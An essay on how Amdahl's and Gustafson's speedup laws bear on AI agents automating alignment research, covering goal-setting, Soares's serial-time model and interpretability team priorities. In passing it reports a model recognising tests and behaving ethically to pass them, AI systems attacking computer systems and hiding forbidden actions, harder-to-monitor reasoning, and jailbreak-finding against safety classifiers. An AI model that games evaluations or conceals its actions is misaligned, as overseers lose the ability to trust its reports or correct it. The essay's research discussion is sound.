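# Gustafson's Law and Automated Alignment Research

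## Two laws of speedup and the question they raise for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of it resembles other machine-learning research. People write tests for deception or sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes), attack models to find inputs that make them misbehave, try new training methods and measure whether behaviour improved. Some of it is closer to philosophy or to drafting a standard, because it involves deciding what counts as deception in a language model, which measurement would reveal it, and what a developer can conclude from a good score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list for the wider field of AI safety, has a chapter on building trustworthy systems that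 runs from specification through design to verification. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

AI agents now do part of this work. These are language models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The paper calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then set AARs to work on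 ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, while humans chose the benchmarks used to judge whether a fix had worked. Adding agents is far cheaper than hiring people, and Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

It is less clear how much sooner that would produce an aligned model. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they asked how much a machine gains from more processors. Their debate produced two formulas.

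### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, doubted that machines built from many processors had much of a future. Amdahl (1967), the paper behind Amdahl's law, contains no equations. Its argument starts from the observation that for about ten years, "data management housekeeping" had made up some 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs. This housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but he considered it highly improbable that the share could be cut to a third of its size. These reductions would leave 13 to 20 percent of the work sequential, so he estimated that a machine could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors handled the rest. He concluded that effort on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by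 nearly as much.

The formula takes two lines. Suppose one worker finishes a job in time 1. A share s of that time goes to serial work, whose steps must wait for one another, and the remaining 1 − s divides evenly among any number of workers. With N workers the serial work still takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s without reaching it. Even a small serial share greatly reduces the speedup. With 1,024 processors, a serial share of 1 percent limits the speedup to 91, and a share of 4 percent limits it to 24.

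By the 1980s this was widely accepted. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) recounts that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 of his own money for a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. A 200-fold speedup corresponds to a serial share of half a percent.

### Gustafson's enlarged problem

In March 1988, John Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, collected Karp's $100. They had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs of the kind their colleagues used for their work. The programs computed the stresses in a loaded beam, a wave travelling past obstacles, and an unstable flow of fluid. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,021 for the beam, 1,020 for the wave and 1,016 for the fluid, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8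 percent. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 201 to 111. Newspapers reported a breakthrough, and some suggested that the Sandia group had disproved a basic law of computing.

Gustafson's explanation was that, outside academic exercises, nobody runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. Engineers choose how fine the grid is and how many time steps to run so that the program finishes in the time they are willing to wait, and when they get a bigger machine they choose a finer grid. Gustafson therefore thought it more realistic to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant". Loading the program and reading its input take about as long as before, while the parallel work grows roughly in proportion to the number of processors.

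This reverses the calculation. Start from the run on the parallel machine and let it take time 1, of which a share s' goes to serial work and 1 − s' to parallel work. During the parallel stretch all N processors are busy, so a single processor would need (1 − s')N to do the same work. It would need s' for the serial work, as before. Since the parallel machine took time 1, the single processor's total is also the ratio between the two:

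scaled speedup = s' + (1 − s')N

Gustafson credited the formula, now known as Gustafson's law, to his Sandia colleague Edwin Barsis. It is a straight line: each further processor adds 1 − s' to the speedup, and there is no ceiling. For N = 1,024, serial shares of 0.4 and 0.8 percent give 1,020 and 1,016. (The 1,021 for the beam needs a share of about 0.3 percent, slightly outside the range in the note.)

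*Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), a longer paper from the same year, also gives the speedups on problems of fixed size, and reports slightly lower scaled speedups for two of the programs.

| Program | Fixed problem | Enlarged problem | Enlarged problem, in Gustafson's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave past obstacles | 637 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
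| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 | 1,016 |
| Loaded beam | 502 | 1,019 | 1,021 |

The fixed-problem column comes from timed runs. A wave problem small enough for one processor took 12,780 seconds there and 20 seconds on all 1,024. The scaled figures are estimates, because nobody ran the scaled problems on one processor. The largest wave problem, a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points, filled 340 megabytes, and each processor had half a megabyte of memory. The engineers instead measured how much time the processors lost to overhead and calculated the speedup from that. If a run of 10,000 seconds contains 40 seconds that a single processor would not have spent, the machine is 99.6 percent efficient, which on 1,024 processors is a speedup of 1,020. For the largest beam problem, with two million elements, they extrapolated that one processor would have needed about 20 years. That figure is a fair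 description of the amount of work, but it doesn't mean anyone had been facing a 20-year wait.

### Why both formulas are right

The Sandia results don't contradict Amdahl's law, because the two formulas measure the serial share of different runs. Amdahl's s is a share of the time that one worker would take, while Gustafson's s' is a share of the time that the parallel machine takes. The parallel run is much shorter, so the same few seconds of serial work make up a far larger part of it. This difference is easy to miss in Gustafson's note, which uses Amdahl's letter s for the Sandia shares.

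Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) resolves this with a small example. Ten processors finish a job in ten seconds, spending six seconds on serial work and four on parallel work, so the serial fraction of the parallel run, s', is 0.6. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Putting 0.6 into Amdahl's formula gives only 1.6, so the laws seem to conflict, but Amdahl's formula requires s, the serial fraction of the time one processor would take. One processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, of which 6 are serial, so s is 6/46, or about 0.13. With that value, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

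The same conversion works in general. One worker needs s' + (1 − s')N in total, and s' of that is serial, so

s = s' / (s' + (1 − s')N)

If D is the denominator, then s is s'/D and (1 − s)/N is (1 − s')/D. Their sum is 1/D, and Amdahl's speedup is one divided by that sum, so it equals D, which is Gustafson's scaled speedup. For the Sandia programs, the conversion turns serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent into 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent, and Amdahl's formula then gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016. Shi accuses Gustafson of mistaking this for an exception to Amdahl's law in his note, which seems a fair reading of the note. But the longer paper already includes the conversion, and Denning wrote in May 1988 that both measures follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about the size of the problem.

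In practice, which law applies depends on what people do with extra workers. If Shi's example gets ninety more processors and the job stays the same, the six serial seconds remain and the parallel part falls from 4 seconds to 0.4. The speedup is then 46/6.4, or 7.2, and adding more processors can't raise it above 7.7. If the users instead enlarge the parallel work tenfold, the run still takes ten seconds. One processor would need 406 seconds, so the scaled speedup is 40.6, but this benefits only someone who has a use for the larger job.

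### The two assumptions

Gustafson's optimism therefore depends on the larger problem being worth solving and on the serial part staying the same size while the parallel part grows.

In physical simulation, it was very safe to assume that the larger problem was worth solving. The wave program replaces a continuous surface with a grid of points and continuous time with small steps. Mathematicians had already studied the conditions under which this method converges on the true solution of the wave equation, and they knew that the error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing plus the length of the time step. An engineer could therefore say before the run that a finer grid would give a closer approximation to the same solution. Nobody had to interpret the extra points, because each one exchanged values with its neighbours according to a fixed rule and together they formed a single picture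 of the wave.

Even here, the amount of work done is different from the quality of the answer, a distinction Denning stressed at the time. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of points. The time step must also shrink with the spacing, so simulating the same period takes twice as many steps and eight times the work. Doing a thousand times the work in the same running time therefore allows a grid about ten times finer, with an error about a tenth as large. (The Sandia group held the number of steps constant for its measurements, so its finest grids simulated a shorter period.) That improvement is still well worth having, but it is much smaller than the increase in work, and a finer grid does not correct a mistake in the equation.

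The serial part stayed small partly because of the engineers' own work. Gustafson and colleagues calculated that sending a full load of data to 1,024 processors one after another would take an hour and twenty minutes, and that time grows with every processor added. They instead had each processor pass the data on to others, like a telephone tree, and the job took less than a minute. Gustafson called the constant serial part a first approximation. Other kinds of work are harder to speed up with such methods. Denning's example is a program that cuts a picture into pieces, finds the outlines in each piece, and then joins the outlines across pieces, with many processors idle during that last stage. Researchers who must combine a thousand experimental results into one judgement may face a similar problem.

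### From processors to researchers

Gustafson's law applies to alignment research only by analogy, because the formula describes identical processors running a single timed program. Research agents duplicate one another's ideas, and research has no agreed unit of problem size. It is also unclear which part of research corresponds to the serial fraction s'. The natural candidate is the conceptual work of deciding what alignment requires, what to measure and what the results imply. That work is hard to automate, but that alone doesn't make it serial. Several people can pursue rival definitions of deception at the same time, and a long chain of dependent steps may be easy to automate.

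Others have made the same comparison for related kinds of work. A January 2026 blog post, *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, predicts that programmers will use coding agents as Sandia's engineers used their processors, to do more work rather than the same work with less effort. It also predicts that teams will keep adding agents until human coordination becomes the limit, at which point Amdahl's ceiling applies again. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model that replaces Amdahl's s with the share of decisions that an agent cannot predict from what it already knows. In this model, Gustafson's law describes people tackling more routine problems in the same time, which Liang calls "exploitation scaling, not exploration scaling". This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions that agents don't learn during a task and that a human must make every novel decision.

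For alignment research, then, are more experiments like a finer grid, or like extra work beside a problem that stays unsolved?

Some alignment research plainly resembles the grid. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model lies under pressure in a given kind of scenario. Adding independent scenarios tightens the estimate at a predictable rate, with four times as many halving the margin of error. But if the developer doesn't know whether honesty in those scenarios predicts honesty in deployment, ten thousand more of the same kind will make the score more precise without answering that question. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) has a term from chip design that fits such work. It calls a stage of computation "value-bounded" when more computing raises throughput without materially improving the result, even if the stage is highly parallel.

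Several people who work on automation suspect that the unsolved part is now what holds the field back. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees the bottleneck as turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which directions matter. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could produce safety assessments that are compelling but badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Carlsmith is more hopeful and expects that a huge amount of checkable research could help people automate conceptual research safely. Whether it does depends on which experiments people choose to run and what they are trying to find out.

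## Stating the goal before measuring the speedup

A speedup compares two times for the same job, so nobody can calculate one for a research programme until its job is defined. For alignment research, that means writing down what the programme must deliver and by when. A team that skips this step can choose between Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law afterwards and report whichever number it prefers.

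### Two numbers from one team

Suppose a team's typical project takes a year, with six months of conceptual work and six months of experiments. AI agents then make the experiments 100 times faster.

If the team continues with the same kind of project, the six months of experiments shrink to about two days. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. If the team instead keeps its old timetable and still spends six months on experiments, it runs a hundred times as many. Gustafson's law gives a speedup of 0.5 + 0.5 × 100, or 50.5, because the team would have needed fifty and a half years to do that much work without agents.

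| What the team does | Conceptual work per year | Experiments per year, in months at the old pace | Total work, relative to before | Original projects finished per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without agents | 6 months | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes the same projects sooner | 11.9 months | 11.9 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Keeps its timetable and runs more experiments | 6 months | 600 | 50.5 | 1 |

A team with a speedup of 50.5 does as much conceptual work per year as it did before the agents arrived, while a team with a speedup of 1.98 does almost twice as much, because the people who used to run experiments now do conceptual work. So if the goal needs both kinds of work in the old proportions, the team with the smaller speedup reaches it first. This assumes that the people who ran the experiments are equally good at conceptual work and that extra experiments don't speed that work up, and either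 assumption could be wrong. If the goal is a very large set of measurements whose meaning everyone already agrees on, 50.5 is the fairer figure.

The deadline matters as much as the deliverable. Suppose the goal takes ten of these projects, one after another, and faster experiments cut the total from ten years to a little over five. If the developer plans to train the model three years from now, the team will miss that deadline even if experiments take no time, so it has to shorten the conceptual work or promise less.

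Anthropic has published a goal in roughly this form. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Both would be judged on the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and a report would compare them. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

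This goal concerns misuse rather than alignment, but alignment teams could copy its format. A reader can judge whether Anthropic met the goal without knowing how many attacks the system tried. It is harder to check whether the work served its larger purpose, which Anthropic hoped would be to help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers. Beating several hundred bounty hunters is progress toward that, but how much is unknown.

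### One-off results and continuing services

Some alignment goals only need to be reached once, such as finding a training method that keeps a model honest even when it is much more capable than the people checking it. Once somebody has such a method and good reason to trust it, finding it again is worth very little. The goal is to find it as soon as possible, so Amdahl's law is the right one to use. Partial results don't bring that date closer unless someone can build the method out of them.

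Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes testing new models before release to see whether they will behave safely in the real world. Each release brings another audit, and each new ability gives the auditors more to check. A model that only answers questions, for example, doesn't need a test of how it behaves with access to a company's servers. Since the workload grows anyway, using agents to do a larger audit is as legitimate as using a bigger computer to run a simulation on a finer grid. If a team once checked 500 scenarios on one model and now checks 5,000 on each of four, its scaled speedup is based on work that people need.

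The technique in Anthropic's post is a good example of work that repeats with every model. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that people can't read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward clear or true descriptions, but the descriptions grew more informative during training on all three models tested. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. Both copies start from the model under study, so each new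 model presumably needs its own pair.

Even a continuing service has deadlines. An auditor usually has to reach a verdict before a release date, and the work within that audit is close to fixed. If the auditors need two weeks to work out what the results mean, running ten thousand more tests won't give them an answer sooner.

The conceptual part can also grow as models get stronger. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0 percent rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Running the same tests a hundred times would have made the measurement more precise without correcting for this. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic instead found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded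 to awareness of being evaluated, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The correction was only partial, so the true figure may be higher.

Someone had to doubt the zero before any of that work could begin. When a new model makes the old tests meaningless, an audit therefore violates Gustafson's assumption that the serial part stays constant.

### Soares's toy model

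Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, used a toy model to argue that when work is finished matters far more than how much of it is done. He was responding to researchers who say their work makes AI more capable but helps alignment even more, and so does good on balance. The argument is about differential technological development, the idea that people should advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

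Soares supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks that different people work on at once. He suggests that 180 people could do this part in five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people could do it in ten, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four chunks that can also run at the same time, but each takes at least 25 years.

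In this model, forty people are enough to finish in 25 years. Four take the long chunks, and the other 36 each work through five of the 180 short chunks. Hiring more people doesn't bring the date forward.

If AI agents do 100 times as much of the parallel work, the 900 person-years become 90,000. Adding the 100 serial person-years gives 90,100, about 90 times the original volume. Gustafson's formula gives the same answer, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 is 90.1. The four long chunks still take 25 years, so the finishing date doesn't change. If the agents instead do the original 900 person-years 100 times faster, the 36 people finish in three months and then wait almost 25 years for the other four people.

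Soares then adds a deadline. If AGI is 26 years away, the programme finishes with a year to spare. Now suppose some research completes all 900 parallel person-years but also brings AGI two years closer. The remaining work still takes 25 years and only 24 are left, so the programme fails. A researcher who measured alignment progress per unit of capability progress would still judge that research to be well worth doing.

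He has two main reasons for thinking that serial time is scarce. First, he believes that alignment still lacks the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation, and that such concepts come slowly. His examples are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rethink the foundations. Second, in his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often build on subtly bad framings until a new generation learns the technical machinery while still young enough to find a different approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years would be enough for a field of any size, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

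Soares also expects very few years between the first AGI-like systems and the point where it is too late, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, the field tends to publish its key insights, computer security is poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it's fine to go on. He accepts, at least for argument's sake, that alignment would by then attract talent and money, which would add many researcher-years but no calendar years.

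The obvious weakness of Soares's model, which he calls a toy, is that the numbers are invented and the conclusion depends heavily on one of them. If the long chunks took two years each, the five-year chunks would set the finishing date, and making those 100 times faster would bring it forward from five years to two. A planner can't learn from the model whether faster experiments will help, but can learn that the length of the longest chain of dependent steps matters more than the serial share of the total effort. Nobody has measured that length for alignment.

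His historical examples also come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are among the most serial kinds of human work. Engineering is much easier to divide, and wartime programmes have sped it up enormously. Defenders of his view answer that engineers can divide a problem only after someone has specified it, and that alignment isn't at that stage. This seems true of making a much stronger model safe, but not of auditing a current one for known failures. The argument about generations depends on the length of human careers. AI agents able to do conceptual research would not need twenty years to grow up with a new framework, though whether agents can do that research is disputed.

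The model also has a problem in that it keeps serial and parallel work separate. Experiments can expose a bad concept early, and some concepts can't be developed until there is something to study. The internal filters of small networks trained on handwritten digits are not interpretable, while those of deep networks trained on large collections of photographs mostly are. Researchers who had only the small networks could have thought for a long time without learning how to interpret the large ones. This complicates Soares's conclusion about capabilities, because some advances use up serial time but also supply the material for serial work.

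The strongest objection to the 25-year figure may be that it assumes a one-off goal. Perhaps nobody needs a complete theory of alignment by a fixed date. Methods that are good enough for today's models could make those models trustworthy helpers in aligning slightly stronger ones, and so on, provided the methods stay ahead of the models. The work would then be ongoing, with a series of short deadlines. But this works only if developers hold off on training models that the methods can't yet align, and Soares has little faith that they will.

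### When the goal moves

Goals also change during the work, and the new goal is often easier to achieve than the old one. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is a recent example.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped to reverse-engineer language models much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. They thought this might even help people anticipate the safety problems of powerful models that nobody had built yet. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added a deadline when he wrote of succeeding at interpretability "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". That is a one-off goal, although the deadline is a level of capability and not a date.

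Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

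Several of the team's reasons come from the current needs of safety work. Developers usually monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, which may work less well as models reason more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

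Another reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to base some of its production monitors on it. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The change moves the team from a one-off goal towards a continuing service, because monitoring and investigations grow with the number of models and incidents. Automated work is therefore worth more under the new goal. A chart of the team's useful output across the change might show a jump in productivity even if no research had become faster, so measurements of speedup should start from a new baseline when the goal changes.

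The reasons based on need suggest that the new goal is better, not just easier, because they would hold even if full reverse-engineering were going well. Unmonitored reasoning is a problem now, and a perfect theory in ten years wouldn't help anyone investigate this year's incidents. The difficulty of the old goal is a weaker reason for the change, because it explains why the team might not reach full understanding but doesn't show that safety doesn't require it.

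Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues distinguish a "North Star", the real goal, from a proxy task that researchers can measure today. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the North Star.

They learned this from their own work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for representing a model's activity as a small number of hopefully meaningful features. For much of 2024, they judged the technique by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activity. This score was easy to measure, and they improved it easily, but it was a poor goal because the improvements taught them little about whether the features gave a usable picture of the model. They learned far more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would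 handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

The same test applies to Anthropic's monitors. Suppose they catch every serious misbehaviour in Claude for the next eighteen months. That would be valuable in itself, but it would be better evidence of progress toward Amodei's goal if the monitoring method also worked on a stronger model before anyone adjusted it. If the team had to rethink the method for every release, the monitors would still be useful but would provide little evidence about future models.

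Some researchers think this tendency is a mistake. A critic commenting on the DeepMind post complained of a "marginalist mindset" in which large parts of the field no longer try to find something that could solve misalignment. On this view, Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all on a ten-year plan. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements and that these can reduce risk substantially. Nanda and colleagues concede that their approach may sacrifice breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep pursuing basic science. The disagreement is largely about whether safety requires a one-off result.

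The old, ambitious goal may also have become less hopeless. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. He reports that most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters are now understandable, and proposes having agents test explanations at scale. If he is right, much of the work toward that goal can also be done in parallel.

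Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to explain why a model lied. testingthewaters points out that the techniques may not apply to the leading labs' models, whose architectures are secret, though at least some of the work probably transfers. Even so, a team that gave up on full understanding because it was too hard should want to know about this work.

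When Anthropic completes or meaningfully modifies a goal in its roadmap, it moves the old version, with its date and wording, to a public archive. A similar archive would help a research team, which could also record why it dropped each goal and what evidence would bring it back. For an interpretability goal, that evidence might be a successful test of Cammarata's claim on a frontier model.

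## Sorting the work by what can be automated, divided and checked

Once a team has written down its goal, it can list the tasks the goal requires and ask which of them AI agents will speed up. A tempting shortcut is to separate the experiments that agents can run from the thinking that people must do, and then to use the thinking as the serial share in Amdahl's law. But a task can be hard to automate without being serial. It's safer to ask four questions about each task:

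1. Can AI agents do it now, with little human help?
2. Can many workers share it, so that twice as many finish in about half the time?
3. Can someone check the result before anyone has to rely on it?
4. Does it need calendar time, whoever does it?

An experiment might test whether ordinary people can tell which of two debating AIs is right. AI can't replace the participants, because the experiment measures their judgement, but a thousand of them can take part on the same afternoon. By contrast, software does nearly all of the work of training a single large model, but the updates have to run in order because each one starts from the result of the last. A planner who counts the debate experiment as serial will wrongly conclude that hiring more people won't speed it up.

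Work can be hard to check even when a test exists in principle, because the test may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes give safe feedback. Researchers can train a model to program better and see whether it does, but they can't responsibly test whether a powerful model would escape human control by giving it a real chance to.

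Here are rough answers for eight tasks as of late 2026:

| Task | Can AI do it? | Can many workers share it? | Can someone check it? | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with hundreds of different settings (a sweep) | Yes | Yes, one run each | Yes, by comparing scores | As long as the longest run |
| Training one large model | Mostly | Within each update, but not across updates | Its test scores, yes; its behaviour when unobserved, poorly | Weeks or months |
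| Reading transcripts for misbehaviour | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by rereading a sample | Little |
| Finding a training fix for a known failure | Yes, if people choose the test | Yes, though agents duplicate ideas | Yes, on a held-out benchmark | A few rounds of training |
| Testing whether people can judge AI debates | No, people are the subjects | Yes | Yes, if the experimenters know the right answers | Time to recruit and run sessions |
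| Designing an honesty metric | It can draft candidates | Rival teams can try rival designs | Only partly, because there is no true measure to compare it with | Several rounds of trial and revision |
| Building a theory of how training generalises | In part | Rival theories, yes; one theory, poorly | On today's models, yes; on stronger ones, not in advance | Unknown and disputed |
| Watching whether a deployed model stays honest for a year | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but only afterwards | A year |

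The honesty metric and the theory of generalisation are closest to what people usually mean by the serial part of the work, but it isn't clear that either is serial. Ten groups could draft ten honesty metrics at once, but they would then have difficulty finding out which is right.

### Why some work is hard to hand over

Most published ways of sorting alignment work focus on what AI can do and what people can check. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds by what it would take to automate them. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment researchers are aiming for. Conceptual research means improving that idea, including how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular model more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt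 describes direct alignment work as engineering and empirical research as science.

His least obvious choice is to group benchmark design with conceptual research. The people who run experiments usually design the benchmarks too, and he thinks this is often the hardest part of their job. But agents could plausibly take over all of empirical research except benchmark design, because there is no reliable signal of progress in deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues divided the work this way in their AAR experiments, with humans choosing the benchmarks.

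Alignment experiments mostly require the same skills as any other machine-learning experiment, and AI companies are already building agents with those skills. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees little need to speed this up. He would rather work on whatever complements it, which may mean specifying better metrics for the agents to optimize.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a clear metric improved, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. They judge normal science by whether an experiment was well run and whether the hypothesis fits the data, and they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or mathematics. They have to judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing, because no such test is available yet. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes work on threat models, overall strategies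 and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

By this definition, it doesn't matter how much conceptual thinking went into a result. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people could test it with mathematics and observation. Work can also change category. Researchers could mostly only argue about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, until models became capable enough to test some of the ideas.

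Carlsmith worries about automating conceptual research for several reasons. People have a poor record of evaluating it, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest, and an AI that learns from their verdicts may learn to exploit their biases. Mistakes may also do more harm. A company whose training run fails can try again, but a flaw in the argument that a dangerous model is safe may be discovered too late. Automating sciences such as biology would be profitable and would help with judging less clear-cut work, but companies may automate AI research first and leave too little time for the other sciences.

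However, the AI only has to match the best human experts, not produce final answers. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions, and they can give feedback on an argument without waiting for a lab experiment. In 2025, Carlsmith already considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also expects automated experiments to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

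One critic replied that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from neuroscience. Two ways of measuring how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger gave about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The critic attributed the difference to a wrong assumption about what one of the methods measured. Carlsmith answered that an experiment could probably test this explanation once an AI had proposed it. The critic responded that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has a gap, but nobody can verify its claim that nothing is missing.

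This seems a serious problem for Carlsmith's optimism about normal science, and it affects number-go-up tasks too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour score of 0 percent was unambiguous, but an agent couldn't have learned from the score alone that the model was recognising the tests.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, divides tasks more simply into crisp and fuzzy ones. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that human judgement of hard fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed. Leike considers most alignment research "not very crisp", which he gives as a reason for starting the AARs on the problem of weak supervision. His essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much progress.

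Leike doesn't think a problem has to be left to humans because it is fuzzy, since people can sometimes make it measurable. For example, researchers who train a strong model with a weaker supervisor score each method by how much of the performance gap between the two it recovers. To measure the alignment of finished models, Anthropic has one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third grades the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. For other problems, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise against it and revising it until it is hard to cheat.

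Leike also points out that decisions based on research taste, such as which result is worth pursuing, take up "only a very small fraction" of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of their research code and reading most of the transcripts. But even a small fraction limits how much automation can speed up the work. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said that a team would want to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of its tasks to multiply its output by very large factors. This restates Amdahl's law. If taste takes 2 percent of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, a team can finish the same projects at most 50 times as fast. The gain will be smaller if faster experiments also give people more results to judge.

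It may be hard to separate out even that 2 percent. A reader of Leike's essay argued that an agent writing ordinary research code makes dozens of fuzzy choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that people can't double-check them all. The reader also worried that closely related models would make the same mistakes, whereas independent research groups tend to make different ones and criticise each other's work.

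### Whether leading researchers can share the work

If conceptual work is serial, adding good conceptual researchers should barely speed it up. Soares thinks this is true of alignment researchers. He says they don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people don't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, each newcomer with the vision to lead a research programme goes in a new direction. For example, he thinks the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, don't help each other. He has tried to get several such people to lead research in the same direction, and failed. He thinks one leader with assistants and good support might go about twice as fast.

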